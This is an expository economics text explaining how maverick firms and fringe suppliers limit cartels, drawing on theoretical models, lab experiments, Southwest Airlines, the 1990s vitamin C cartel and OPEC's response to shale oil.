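One real-world example is Southwest Airlines, which began as a small regional carrier with low fares. Southwest carried about 10 percent of US domestic passengers in 1995 and about 20 percent in 2019. Over much of that period, it also lost most of its cost advantage. In 2002, flying one seat for one mile cost Southwest 7.4 cents, compared with an average of 10.3 cents for the long-established airlines. The gap had shrunk to 19 percent by 2007 and 7 percent by 2014, and in 2012 and 2013 Southwest's costs were slightly above the average.

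Under the model, both changes should have made Southwest more cooperative, and Kwoka and colleagues find signs that they did. A 2013 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that Southwest had cut nearly 10 percent of its domestic departures since 2007, adopting the "capacity discipline" of its larger rivals. Airlines had other reasons to fly less after the 2008 recession, but the report found that other low-cost airlines were adding flights anyway. On a 2011 investor call, Delta's chief executive announced further capacity cuts, the chief executives of United and American followed with assurances of their own, and Southwest's chief executive promised to keep capacity flat "or slightly down".

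Kwoka, Hearle and Alepin, in *From the Fringe to the Forefront* (2016), studied routes in 2009 and 2010 and found that Southwest's presence lowered the established airlines' fares by about 27 percent on average. The reduction was 21 percent where Southwest had less than a quarter of the passengers on a route. There was a further reduction of 8.9 percent where its share was between a quarter and a half, and of 7.4 percent where it was between a half and three quarters. Above three quarters, Southwest still held fares down, but its larger share brought no further reduction.

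This pattern fits a maverick that becomes less aggressive as it grows. It also fits ordinary market power, because an airline with more than three quarters of a route has few rivals left to undercut or cooperate with. The cost figures allow another test, which Kwoka and colleagues did not run. Southwest's cost advantage widened again after 2014, to about 13 percent in 2018. If costs drive its conduct, it should have become somewhat more aggressive in those years, unless its greater size offset the effect.

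### A taste for beating rivals

Low costs and spare capacity should give a firm a large market share, yet competition authorities often describe mavericks as small. Engel and Ockenfels suggest that personality may explain some mavericks. A manager who enjoys being ahead might give up some profit to leave rivals with even less.

To test this, they first had participants make 32 choices about dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner. Rivalrous participants gave up money of their own to widen the gap, selfish ones maximized their own payoff, and generous ones gave up money to help the partner. A few days later, participants played sellers in 31 markets, each with two incumbents and one entrant. Production cost nothing, and the price was 100 minus the total quantity. The incumbents sold alone for ten rounds while the entrant watched. The entrant then joined for another ten,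 which surprised the incumbents. Nine markets had a rivalrous entrant, eleven a selfish one and eleven a generous one.

On average, the entrant's personality made no difference. Sellers chose about 33 units each in the two-seller rounds and about 25 each in the three-seller rounds, as standard theory predicts for people who care only about their own profit. An effect appeared only when Engel and Ockenfels accounted for how competitive each market had been before entry. Rivalrous entrants made a market more competitive than generous ones did only if the incumbents had been selling 31 units or fewer each. If the incumbents had colluded perfectly, at 25 units each, then in the statistical model each seller's output after entry was 3.75 units higher with a rivalrous entrant than with a generous one, and 3.84 units higher with a selfish entrant than with a generous one.

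That last number weakens the psychological explanation, because entrants who wanted only money did as much as those who wanted to win. Profit alone gives them an incentive. An entrant who expects two colluding incumbents to cut back from 25 units to 18.75 each makes the most profit by selling 31.25. If the incumbents were already competing at 33 each, there would be no collusion to disrupt, and the entrant would do best with about 25.

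One finding does favour rivalry as a separate cause. Incumbents facing a rivalrous entrant, but not those facing a selfish one, sold less than their earlier behaviour predicted, by about 2.4 units each per round, excluding the last round. The estimate falls to 1.6 units and loses statistical significance if the last round is included. Incumbents who had settled on similar quantities before entry did not cut back at all, which suggests that a well-established understanding can withstand an aggressive newcomer. Both results are weak evidence, because only nine markets had a rivalrous entrant and most of those entrants were students who were only mildly rivalrous.

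Aggression might even raise a firm's profit. In the theory behind the experiment, incumbents who know that an entrant is moderately rivalrous sell about 22 units each, while the entrant sells about 33. The entrant then earns about 741, compared with 625 if all three firms cared only about profit. A firm that cared only about profit could therefore gain by appointing a combative manager, provided its rivals knew about it. Engel and Ockenfels note that firms planning to compete hard may choose aggressive people to run them, in which case the manager's personality would be a result of the firm's strategy.

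### What happens after a maverick stops

A maverick may stop undercutting its rivals because one of them buys it. *Mergers, Mavericks, and Tacit Collusion* (Darai, Roux and Schneider, 2019) reports the experiment that Fruits criticized, in which price-cutters attracted the most merger offers. Sellers made more merger offers when prices were close to cost. By contrast, the 2013 version of *Maverick* reports that incumbents had too little incentive to buy out a rivalrous entrant. The rules of the two markets may explain the difference. In the first market, the seller with the lowest price took every sale, so its rivals had much to gain from a merger. In the second, all three sellers could sell something at the same price.

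Coordination can return if a firm stops undercutting its rivals but stays in the market. In *Tacit collusion in auctions and conditions for its facilitation and prevention*, Li and Plott (2009) set up auctions in which bidders quickly learned not to bid against one another. Changes to the auction rules that should have weakened the collusion did not break it. It broke only when Li and Plott secretly changed some bidders' valuations so that two of them wanted the same item.

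According to Engel and Ockenfels's account, the experiment had eight bidders and eight items, and valuations changed for two of the items for two periods. The bidders with the new valuations began to compete, others retaliated, and a price war followed. The change made these bidders mavericks only temporarily, and after a while the group was colluding again.

Airline fares did not recover in the same way. Daraban and Fournier (2009) found that incumbents began cutting fares before low-cost airlines arrived on a route, and that fares stayed lower even after Southwest left. Southwest could return to a route it had abandoned, so an incumbent worried about that would have had a reason to keep fares down. The bidders in the auction, by contrast, had no reason to expect another change in valuations.

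## How outside suppliers limit a cartel's price and size

Fringe suppliers can limit a cartel's price even if their costs are ordinary and their managers are not aggressive. Each supplier expands until its last unit costs as much to make as it sells for, so it produces more when the price rises, and the cartel loses a sale for each extra unit the supplier sells.

### The demand that outsiders leave

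Suppose ten identical firms sell to buyers who together want 10(1 − p) units at a price of p. Making q units costs a firm q²/2, so its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) is q. A firm that takes the price as given therefore supplies p units. If all ten do this, the price settles at 0.5 and each firm sells half a unit.

Now three of the firms form a cartel. The other seven supply 7p units, so the residual demand is 10(1 − p) − 7p, or 10 − 17p. At a price of 0.5 the cartel could sell 1.5 units. If it raises the price by 10 percent, to 0.55, buyers cut their purchases by a tenth, from 5 units to 4.5, the outsiders increase their sales from 3.5 to 3.85, and the cartel's sales fall by more than half, to 0.65. At 0.6 the cartel would sell nothing, because the outsiders alone could supply everything buyers wanted.

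The cartel's best price is the one a monopolist would choose if the residual demand were its whole market. Kaplow and Shapiro (2007), in *Antitrust*, give the standard rule that such a seller's markup, (p − mc)/p, equals one divided by the elasticity of the demand it faces. Here p is price, mc is marginal cost, and the elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent.

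To apply the rule to a cartel with a fringe, let s be the cartel's share of sales, e the elasticity of market demand and f the elasticity of the fringe's supply. A price rise of 1 percent reduces total purchases by e percent and increases the outsiders' sales by f percent. Since the outsiders make a fraction 1 − s of all sales, the cartel loses e + (1 − s)f percent of the market, which is (e + (1 − s)f)/s percent of its own sales. Its markup is therefore

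(p − mc)/p = s/(e + (1 − s)f).

If a cartel has 80 percent of sales and e is 1, its markup is 57 percent of the price when f is 2 and 27 percent when f is 10. With a marginal cost of $6, the price is $14 in the first case and about $8.20 in the second. If the outsiders could not expand at all, f would be zero and the price would be $30.

Market share alone is thus a poor guide to a cartel's power. A cartel with half of all sales has a markup of 40 percent if f is 0.5, which is higher than the markup of the cartel with 80 percent of sales when f is 10. A share measured before the price rise is also misleading, because the cartel loses share as the outsiders expand. The formula holds only at the price the cartel ends up charging, and as Kaplow and Shapiro note, the elasticity of demand may be different at that price.

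The elasticity of the fringe's supply also depends on how long the outsiders have to respond. A workshop can add a late shift within a week and build a second plant within two years, by which time new firms can also open. A price that is profitable in a cartel's first year may therefore be too high by its third year.

### Why firms would rather stay outside

In the example so far, three firms have joined the cartel and seven have not, for no stated reason. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) let identical firms, all with rising marginal costs, choose whether to join. Those that join set the price that maximizes their joint profit, divide the output equally and make no payments to one another.

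Outsiders earn more than cartel members. Both sell at the same price, and an outsider could match a member's profit by producing the same amount. But it earns more by producing until its marginal cost equals the price, while a member stops before that point.

Members nevertheless gain from each recruit. If the enlarged cartel kept the old price and left every firm's output unchanged, the recruit would add an outsider's profit, which is higher than a member's, to the cartel's total. Spreading the same output evenly among the members would then lower their total costs, and choosing a new price could only add to their profit. So every firm wants the cartel to grow, as long as another firm is the one to join. The economist George Stigler had made the same point about mergers in 1950, writing that a promoter could expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm.

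It might seem to follow that every member will leave. But a departure makes the cartel smaller and lowers the price, so a member has to compare its present profit with what it would earn outside a smaller cartel. Write in(k) for a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and out(k) for an outsider's. No member wants to leave if

out(k − 1) ≤ in(k),

and no outsider wants to join if

in(k + 1) ≤ out(k).

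d'Aspremont and colleagues call the first condition internal stability and the second external stability. A cartel is stable if it meets both.

In this model, a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. The proof starts with a "cartel" of one firm, which does at least as well as under competition because it could always choose the competitive price. If no outsider wants to join, this cartel is stable. If one does, a firm must earn more inside a two-firm cartel than outside a one-firm cartel, which is also the condition for a member of the two-firm cartel to stay. The same question then arises for a third firm, and so on. The process stops when no outsider wants to join or none remain, and either way the last cartel is stable.

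The argument fails for a market of infinitely many tiny firms, where one firm's departure would not affect the price. Every member would therefore gain by leaving, and no cartel could last.

### Three members out of ten

d'Aspremont and colleagues illustrate the result with the costs used above and a demand of n(1 − p) for n firms. A cartel of k members faces a residual demand of n − (2n − k)p, and its most profitable price is

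p = 2n²/(4n² − k²).

Each member makes n/(2n + k) units and earns n²/(2(4n² − k²)), which equals p/4. An outsider makes p units and earns p²/2, which is more than p/4 whenever the price is above 0.5. With ten firms, the formulas give these results:

| Members | Price | Member's profit | Outsider's profit | Member's profit if it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.1253 | 0.1256 | 0.1250 |
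| 2 | 0.505 | 0.1263 | 0.1275 | 0.1256 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.1279 | 0.1308 | 0.1275 |
| 4 | 0.521 | 0.1302 | 0.1356 | 0.1308 |
| 5 | 0.533 | 0.1333 | 0.1422 | 0.1356 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.1667 | no outsiders | 0.1965 |

Only the cartel of three is stable. Its members earn 0.1279, less than the 0.1308 outsiders earn, but a member that left would earn only 0.1275 because the price would fall from 0.512 to 0.505. Members of any larger cartel would gain by leaving, and an outsider would gain by joining a cartel of one or two. The stable cartel raises the price by just over 2 percent, whereas a cartel of all ten firms would raise it by a third.

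For small price rises above 0.5, an outsider gains about twice as much as a member, so a member stays only if leaving would more than halve the rise. The rise is roughly proportional to the square of the number of members. When a cartel shrinks from three members to two, the square falls from 9 to 4, which is less than half, so all three stay. When it shrinks from four to three, the square falls only from 16 to 9, so a member gains by leaving.

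The number of firms doesn't affect this comparison, and in the example three is the only stable cartel size whenever the market has at least four firms. With a hundred firms, a cartel of three would raise the price from 0.5000 to 0.5001. d'Aspremont and colleagues leave open whether stable cartels always become insignificant in large markets. Papahristodoulou (2018), in *Internal and External Cartel Stability*, tried other slopes for demand and marginal cost and found that the stable cartel still had three members, regardless of the number of firms, as long as marginal cost rose steeply enough.

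The result is more sensitive to how outsiders behave. Price-taking outsiders expand without considering that their own output lowers the price. In *Stable cartels with a Cournot fringe*, Shaffer instead modeled outsiders that account for this effect, each choosing its most profitable output given what every other firm produces (Cournot competition). The cartel chooses its output first, and the outsiders respond. With constant marginal costs and linear demand, the stable cartel then contains just over half the firms, or six in an industry of ten.

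That larger cartel still raises the price only slightly. If production costs nothing and buyers want 1 − p units at price p, the price is 0.091 when all ten firms compete, 0.100 with the stable cartel of six, and 0.500 with all ten in the cartel. In the cartel of six, each member sells 0.083 units while each outsider sells 0.100. Members stay because a firm that left would still sell 0.083 units, but at a price of 0.083 instead of 0.100. With similar outsiders but rising marginal costs, Papahristodoulou found stable cartels of only four or five members in markets of 12 and 15 firms.

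In all these models, a firm that leaves expects the rest to carry on as a slightly smaller cartel. If it expected them to stop colluding, each member of the full cartel in the ten-firm example would compare its profit of 0.1667 with the competitive profit of 0.125, and all ten would stay. The models also cover only a single period, whereas in a market for a resource that runs out, time can favour the cartel. d'Aspremont and colleagues cite models of this kind, including Stephen Salant's 1976 model of the world oil market. If all firms begin with equal reserves, the outsiders sell theirs first and eventually leave the cartel as the only supplier.

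### When outsiders leave the temptation to cheat unchanged

These single-period models also assume that members keep to the agreed price. In repeated play, outsiders can lower a member's profit from cooperating (C), from cheating (D) and under punishment (N), so the minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation, (D − C)/(D − N), may rise or fall.

In the earlier example, small workshops cut the profit of each of two large firms to $160 a week. Either large firm could undercut slightly and earn almost $320, while a price war would leave both with nothing. The threshold is therefore 160/320, or one half, the same as before the workshops arrived. It would still be one half if the workshops sold 90 units and left each large firm with $20 a week.

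Capuano (2005), in *Abuse of Competitive Fringe*, proves that when demand is linear and the large firms have constant marginal costs, the fringe reduces the profit from colluding and the profit from cheating by the same proportion. The fringe therefore doesn't affect whether the large firms can sustain collusion.

A fringe does not make cheating on such a cartel more tempting, but it may still prevent the cartel from forming by leaving it too little profit to be worth the trouble.

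### When outsiders help the cartel

Capuano argues that a fringe can make collusion easier, whereas the European Commission treats it as a safeguard against collusion. In Capuano's model, two large firms and the fringe each have a cost of q²/2 for producing q units, so their marginal costs rise with output. The large firms set their prices, and the lower one becomes the market price. A large firm that undercuts the other must serve all the customers the fringe doesn't serve.

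When demand is 1 − p and there are no outsiders, the large firms can sustain their best joint price if their discount factor is at least 0.91. One outsider lowers this threshold to 0.89, and a second lowers it to 0.84. A third lowers it to zero, so the firms would cooperate even if they cared nothing about the future.

With three outsiders, the collusive price is 0.1875 and each large firm sells 0.125 units. If one undercuts slightly, it has to sell 0.25 units, the last of which costs 0.25 to make, more than the price. Its profit is 0.0156, the same as it earned by cooperating. If there were a fourth outsider, cheating would reduce its profit. Extra outsiders make the residual demand more sensitive to price, so the large firms choose a lower joint price, and at that price a firm gains nothing by also serving its rival's customers.

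This result depends on the cheating firm's obligation to serve every buyer who comes to it. If it could turn buyers away once its marginal cost reached the price, it would sell 0.1875 units and earn 0.0176, about an eighth more than by cooperating, so the cartel would again need a threat to restrain it. The gain from cheating would shrink as the fringe grew, to about 3 percent of the collusive profit with nine outsiders, but would never disappear. Some sellers must honour a published price for every customer, but most can run out of stock or quote a long delivery time.

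Capuano's thresholds for smaller fringes also depend on the punishment for cheating. The model has infinitely many possible outcomes when the large firms compete, and Capuano uses a symmetric one as the punishment. A harsher outcome would lower the thresholds of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.84. The threshold with three outsiders would still be zero, because a firm that gains nothing by cheating needs no punishment to deter it.

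### An outsider with lower costs

A single large outsider that can make the product more cheaply than any cartel member is a much greater threat than small price-taking suppliers. *Cooperation in the Presence of an Advantaged Outsider* (Cheikbossian and Mahenc, 2012) studies this case, using "fringe" for the colluding firms, the reverse of the usual meaning. In its model, n firms with a marginal cost of c collude on output, while an outsider with no production costs chooses its most profitable output every period. The price is 1 minus total output.

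Enforcement matters only if collusion raises the firms' profits, and here it does not for a small group. Each of the n firms earns (1 − 2c)²/(n + 2)² when everyone competes and (1 − 2c)²/(9n) when the group colludes. Three firms earn less by colluding, since 1/27 is less than 1/25. Four firms earn the same either way, and groups of five or more earn more by colluding. When the group cuts its output, the outsider produces more and takes much of the benefit, much as the efficient supplier did in the auction example based on Loertscher and Marx's definition of a maverick. The outsider's cost advantage does not affect this result, because (1 − 2c)² appears in both profits.

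For groups that do gain, Cheikbossian and Mahenc consider a punishment in which all n firms flood the market for one period and then return to cooperating. If the firms can lose enough in that period to cancel the value of all their later cooperation, the threshold is ((n − 1)/(n + 1))², the same as for n firms using this punishment with no outsider. As with the workshops, the outsider reduces the profits from cooperating and from cheating in the same proportion.

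A large cost disadvantage can weaken the punishment. Firms with high costs lose more when they flood the market, so they must value the future more to do it. For five colluding firms, a large enough cost gap raises that threshold from 0.44 to 0.54. For eight, it rises only from 0.605 to 0.608, and with nine or more the cost gap has no effect.

These results assume an outsider that responds to the group's output and never retaliates. If the outsider were a price-taker with constant costs and unlimited capacity, the price could not stay above the outsider's costs for long. An outsider that limits its output to protect its own profit gives the cartel more room to raise the price.

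### When outside capacity undermines the cartel

The simplest case in which outsiders make collusion harder is when firms have fixed capacity. In *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010), firms have the same constant marginal cost but different capacities, and they compete on price repeatedly. Outsiders charge slightly less than the cartel and sell everything they can make. The members share the remaining demand in proportion to their capacities, so every member has unused capacity.

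A member that cheats can fill its plant at almost the cartel price, however much the outsiders sell, and any cheating leads to permanent competition at cost. Outside capacity therefore reduces C but leaves D and N alone, and the threshold must rise. If K is the total capacity in the market, K_in the cartel's capacity and D(c) the amount buyers want at a price equal to cost, the cartel can sustain some price above cost only if

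δ > (K − D(c))/K_in.

In one example, eight firms have no production costs and face a demand of 1 − p. The largest firm has a capacity of 0.4, five have 0.2 each and two have 0.1 each, for a total of 1.6. A cartel of all eight needs a discount factor above 0.375 (0.6/1.6). A cartel of the largest firm and two of the 0.2-capacity firms has a capacity of only 0.8 and needs a discount factor above 0.75.

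Outsiders limit the price as well. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cartel of eight could charge 0.5, but the cartel of three only 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.8, the cartel of three could charge only 0.04, because its members would cheat at any higher price.

The cartel of three is nonetheless the stable one when firms are patient. Each middle-sized member uses an eighth of its capacity and earns 0.0025 per period, while an outsider of the same size earns 0.02. The member stays because the other two could not keep the price above cost without it. If a middle-sized outsider joined, the price would double to 0.2, but its own profit would fall from 0.02 to 0.008. One of the smallest firms would lose proportionally more by joining, with its profit falling from 0.01 to 0.0025.

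Larger firms are thus more willing to join, since their joining raises the price more and they give up a smaller fraction of their sales. Bos and Harrington show that a sufficiently small firm never joins and that, if firms are patient enough, some group of the largest firms always forms a stable cartel. In the earlier example of three firms sharing a profit of 100, the smallest firm broke up the coordination by cheating. Here the sharing rule gives every member the same incentive constraint, and a small firm stays out of the cartel instead of joining and cheating.

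A merger between two outsiders can lead them to join the cartel. In another of Bos and Harrington's examples, two firms with capacities of 0.4 form a cartel, while three firms with 0.2 and three with 0.1 stay out. The cartel's price is 0.05. If two of the firms with 0.2 merge, the merged firm is large enough to gain by joining, and the price rises to 0.25 with no change in the market's total capacity. When Bos and Harrington simulated mergers at random, those between medium-sized firms usually had the largest effects in markets with seven or more firms. With five firms, a merger of the two smallest had the largest effect.

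The threat of prosecution also affects which firms join a cartel. *Competition Policy and Cartel Size*, by Bos and Harrington, finds that a competition authority makes the most inclusive stable cartels less inclusive, because some small firms that would have joined stay out. The authority's effect on the least inclusive stable cartels is less predictable, and they may become larger.

In the 2010 model, existing members always want more firms to join, but a real cartel might turn away a firm it does not trust. Bos and Harrington suggest this as one possible reason Chinese producers were not part of the vitamin C cartel.

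Members may also have a financial reason to keep a small firm out. *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm* (Madio and Pignataro, 2022) models three firms that choose quantities, two with unlimited capacity and one with limited capacity. If the small firm's capacity is tiny, it has no incentive to cheat, because it already sells everything it can make. As its capacity grows, a cartel of all three becomes harder to sustain, because the large firms have to hold back more output to make room for it. At intermediate sizes the cartel becomes easier to sustain again, because the small firm can produce its full share but lacks the spare capacity to profit fully from cheating. Beyond a certain size, further capacity makes no difference.

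The large firms may therefore prefer to leave a very small firm outside the cartel, where it can do them little harm. The small firm may also decide to stay out. If the three firms cannot sustain a cartel together, the small one may enable the other two to collude by announcing that it will not take part, and all three then earn more than they would by competing.

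## What outside suppliers did to real cartels

Illegal cartels try to leave no evidence, so economists can seldom check these models against actual costs and quotas. The vitamin cartels of the 1990s are an exception. Roche, a Swiss drug company, and 20 other manufacturers fixed the prices of 16 vitamin products, and the prosecutions and lawsuits that followed made their internal records public. Connor (2006), in *The Great Global Vitamins Conspiracy*, puts the cartels' total sales at more than $30 billion. Six of the 16 cartels broke down before any authority intervened, and the largest of those six was in vitamin C.

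### Four firms and a cheaper process

The vitamin C cartel lasted from January 1991 to August 1995. Roche made about 46 percent of world output, Takeda of Japan 26 percent, and the German firms E. Merck and BASF 10 and 7 percent. Outsiders made the remaining 11 percent. The four members froze their relative shares at the 1990 level and each autumn converted them into tonnages for the coming year. Every three months their managers met to check one another's reported sales against official trade statistics. The check worked well because each firm had only one or two vitamin C plants, usually in its home country.

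The price rose by more than 30 percent while Roche's unit cost hardly changed. Igami and Sugaya (2021), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, estimate that by the spring of 1993 the price had reached the level a monopolist would have chosen. They estimate that the cartel cost buyers $895 million compared with competition among the four firms.

Meanwhile, a cheaper way to make vitamin C was spreading in China. Researchers at a government laboratory had developed it in the mid-1980s, and it worked in smaller plants than the established process. It had little effect on the world market at first because the Chinese state controlled exports. In 1992 the war in Bosnia disrupted the supply of vitamin C to the former socialist countries, and the Chinese government encouraged state-owned firms to produce more and private firms to enter. More than 20 producers had entered by 1995. The cartel kept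 underestimating them and set its 1995 quotas assuming that outside supply would stay at its 1994 level.

As outside supply grew, the members argued about quotas. Takeda complained that keeping the 1990 shares was unreasonable. The three European firms once threatened to abandon the agreement unless Takeda cut its sales, and Takeda gave way. The last recorded meeting was on 24 August 1995. The price then took about a year to return to its earlier level, because some customers had contracts lasting six to twelve months.

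### Measuring the incentive to collude

To measure each member's incentive constraint, Igami and Sugaya first estimated demand, using data from 112 months in which the firms were probably competing. They estimated that a price rise of $1 per kilogram reduced purchases by about 330 tonnes a month, compared with average total sales of about 3,700 tonnes a month.

They then estimated each firm's costs from its sales in the same months, assuming Cournot competition. When a firm expands, the price falls on everything it sells, so a large firm loses more from the lower price than a small one does. If a small firm still chooses not to expand, its costs must be high. Given the estimated demand, an extra 1,000 tonnes a month would lower the price by about $3. Roche sold about 1,750 tonnes a month in the competitive months, when the average price was $11.21, which implies a cost of roughly $6. BASF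 sold about 170 tonnes a month, which implies a cost of nearly $11. The full estimates for late 1990 are $6.26 for Roche, $9.44 for Takeda, $10.72 for E. Merck and $11.13 for BASF. The estimate for Roche is close to the figure in its internal accounts.

Igami and Sugaya used demand and costs to calculate what each firm would earn every month by cooperating, by cheating and under competition. A firm that cheated would earn extra profit for three months before the other members detected it in the trade statistics, and the firms would then compete permanently. The members expected this punishment, since they had warned one another that a breach would bring back low prices.

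Igami and Sugaya also assumed an annual discount factor of 0.8. That is low for a large company, but it allows for the chance that the cartel would end for some unrelated reason, and the division heads running it might not stay in their jobs. In the model, the cartel would have been unstable almost from the start with a lower value and might never have failed with a higher one. The model's success in dating the collapse is therefore weak evidence in its favour. Better evidence comes from applying the same discount factor to vitamin A, vitamin E and beta carotene, where Roche's incentive to collude stays clearly positive until the prosecutions of 1999.

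In the vitamin C cartel, Roche at first had the least reason of the four members to cheat, but by 1995 it had the most. Igami and Sugaya conclude that its incentive to collude had probably turned negative by the time the cartel collapsed, although their central estimate for August 1995 is still $329,000 above zero. An investigator who looked only at conduct would probably have called Takeda the maverick, because Takeda was the member that kept demanding a bigger quota.

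### Why the low-cost leader lost interest

Cheap Chinese vitamin C weakened the commitment of the one low-cost member the most, and a small example shows why. Two firms sell in a market where the price is 10 minus total sales. The leader has no production costs, and its rival has a cost of 2 per unit. If they compete by choosing quantities, the leader sells 4 units and the rival sells 2. They form a cartel with quotas of two thirds for the leader and one third for the rival, and cut their total sales to the amount the leader would choose as a monopolist. Outsiders then arrive and sell one or two units whatever the price.

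| Outsiders' sales | Leader's quota | Leader's share if the two compete | Leader's profit, cooperating | Leader's profit, cheating | Leader's profit, competing | Discount factor the leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 16.7 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 67% | 69% | 13.5 | 14.1 | 13.4 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 67% | 71% | 10.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | None is high enough |

(Shares are of the two firms' combined sales.)

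As outsiders take more of the market, the competitive price falls towards the rival's cost. Under competition, the rival would then sell much less and the leader's share would rise, but the leader's cartel quota does not reflect this gain. Once outsiders sell two units, the leader earns more by competing than by cooperating, so the threat of competition cannot keep it in the cartel. The rival becomes more willing to cooperate as the market left to the cartel shrinks, and the discount factor it needs to stay in falls from 0.31 to 0.11.

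If both firms had the same cost, each would need a discount factor of 0.53 no matter how much the outsiders sold. Igami and Sugaya find the same for vitamin C, where Roche's constraint would never have failed if the four members' costs had been equal. These results agree with Capuano's proof that a fringe can leave the temptation to cheat unchanged, because the proof assumes that the large firms have identical costs.

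A bigger quota might have kept Roche in the cartel. Igami and Sugaya find that some reallocation of quotas would have been enough but consider it impractical. Whenever a member asked to revise the quotas, the leading European producers refused because they thought the bargaining would never end.

Hypothetical mergers also show how much the cost differences mattered. If a merger in 1990 had closed BASF's high-cost plant, leaving three firms, the cartel's incentive to collude in August 1995 would have been 47 percent higher. A merger that closed Takeda's plant instead would have reduced the incentive by 35 percent, because it would have removed the firm whose costs were closest to Roche's. With only Roche and BASF left, the incentive would have fallen by 98 percent, so a cartel of two very unequal firms would have been less stable than the actual cartel of four.

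### Chinese supply or weaker demand?

Demand for vitamin C weakened after 1994, just as the Chinese producers were expanding. To separate the two causes, Igami and Sugaya recalculated Roche's incentive to collude from 1995 onwards under different scenarios. If demand had held up, the incentive would have stayed above its actual 1991 level even with the full Chinese expansion, and the cartel could have survived. If demand had weakened but Chinese exports had stopped growing after 1994, the incentive in 1995 would have been about as low as in 1994, but still positive. In this version of the model, neither change alone explains the collapse, but the two together do.

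Chinese growth probably mattered more than that comparison suggests. All the scenarios include the expansion of 1992 to 1994, so they measure only the effect of the final phase of that growth. Igami and Sugaya also assume that the world price did not affect Chinese exports, reasoning that state-owned firms were building plants for political reasons. When they instead let exports rise with the price, as an ordinary competitive fringe's would, Chinese growth plays a larger part in the collapse. They prefer the simpler version because the others predict cartel prices somewhat higher than the actual ones.

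Another of their calculations suggests that the cartel could start only because its members failed to foresee the Chinese expansion. If the members had forecast it correctly, their incentive to collude would have been negative in 1991. They also could not have deterred the newcomers by charging less, because a price low enough to do that would have left too little profit to make a cartel worthwhile. Inviting the newcomers to join was no easier. Sugaya told Blumberg (2022), in *Collusion Course*, that bringing so many entrants into a cartel is very difficult.

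By the late 2000s the Chinese producers had grown from a fringe to dominate the world market. They were also restricting their own exports, which led to a new round of antitrust cases.

### How the other vitamin cartels ended

Outsiders had about 1 percent of the market in vitamins A and E and none in beta carotene, and the cartels in all three products lasted until 1999. Vitamin E is the most useful comparison with vitamin C because both had four large producers, so the number of members cannot explain why the vitamin E cartel lasted and the vitamin C cartel did not. But demand for vitamin E kept growing, so the comparison separates the effect of outsiders from that of demand no better than the simulations do.

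In an earlier draft of their article, Igami and Sugaya (2017) identify the outsiders that were expanding in each of the six markets where the cartel broke down.

| Vitamin | Outsiders' share in the early 1990s | Outsiders that expanded |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 23% | Chinese producers |
| B2 | 13% | Archer Daniels Midland (US) |
| B6 | 19% | Chinese producers |
| B9 (folic acid) | 3% | Chinese producers |
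| C | 11% | Chinese producers |
| H (biotin) | 3% | Il Sung (South Korea) |

The outsiders' initial share was a poor predictor of whether a cartel would survive. It averaged 12 percent in these six markets and about 9 percent in the eight other categories with figures. The largest fringe was in vitamin B12, where outsiders, mainly the British drug company Glaxo, had 31 percent, yet that cartel survived until the prosecutions. The folic acid and biotin cartels began with 97 percent of their markets and still collapsed. Growth in outside supply therefore seems to have been more dangerous than its initial size, as the theory would suggest. A cartel can allow for a stable fringe when it sets its price and quotas, but growing fringes repeatedly surprised these cartels.

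Connor argues that the cartels were well protected from entry because new plants took years to build and the members controlled 93 percent of supply on average. That protection held in most of the 16 markets but was weaker in vitamin C, where the Chinese process worked in small plants, and in vitamin B2, where Archer Daniels Midland bought an existing plant.

Prosecution ended the other ten cartels. In late 1996 Archer Daniels Midland, which was already cooperating with the US government in a citric acid case, gave investigators their first information about the vitamin cartels. An outsider in one vitamin market helped bring down cartels in markets where it was not a threat. The French firm Rhône-Poulenc applied for amnesty in January 1999, partly because it wanted regulators to approve a merger with Hoechst. Within two months Roche and BASF pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $725 million in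 US fines.

Six of the 16 cartels (38 percent) broke down while outsiders were expanding, and prosecution ended the other ten (62 percent). The first figure may understate what outsiders can do, since they might later have undone the ten cartels that the authorities stopped. The 16 cases are also far from independent, because the same few companies ran most of the cartels and economic liberalization in China affected four of the six that collapsed.

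The vitamin cases also show why it is hard to separate breakdowns caused by entry from those caused by cheating. If Igami and Sugaya are right, the vitamin C cartel failed because Chinese entry and weaker demand left Roche without enough reason to keep to its quota. A researcher could reasonably attribute that failure to cheating, entry, or weaker demand.

### Shale oil and OPEC

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has a much larger fringe than any of the vitamin cartels had. The fringe includes American companies that extract oil from shale, a dense rock they must fracture before the oil will flow. They can bring a new well into production within months, while a large offshore field takes years. Output from a shale well also falls steeply in its first years, so shale supply drops fairly quickly when companies stop drilling. It therefore responds to price faster than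 the supply of most other oil.

US crude output rose by more than 3 million barrels a day between 2010 and 2014, largely because of shale. The oil price then fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in January 2016. In November 2014 OPEC decided not to cut its output to support the price. A cut would have meant giving up more sales to the shale companies. Low prices reduced US output but did not drive the shale industry out of business. In late 2016 OPEC agreed on joint cuts with Russia and several other producers, and the wider group became known as OPEC+.

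The markup formula for a cartel with a fringe shows what OPEC stood to gain by enlarging the group. If a group with 35 percent of world output acts as a single seller, and the elasticities of demand and outside supply are both 0.5, its best markup is 42 percent of the price. Recruiting producers with another 15 percent of output raises the markup to 67 percent, because the group has more sales and fewer outsiders. If the group stays at 35 percent but the elasticity of outside supply doubles to 1, as it might when shale replaces slower sources, the markup falls to 30 percent. OPEC has never acted as a single seller, so its real markup would be lower in every case, but it would change in the same directions.

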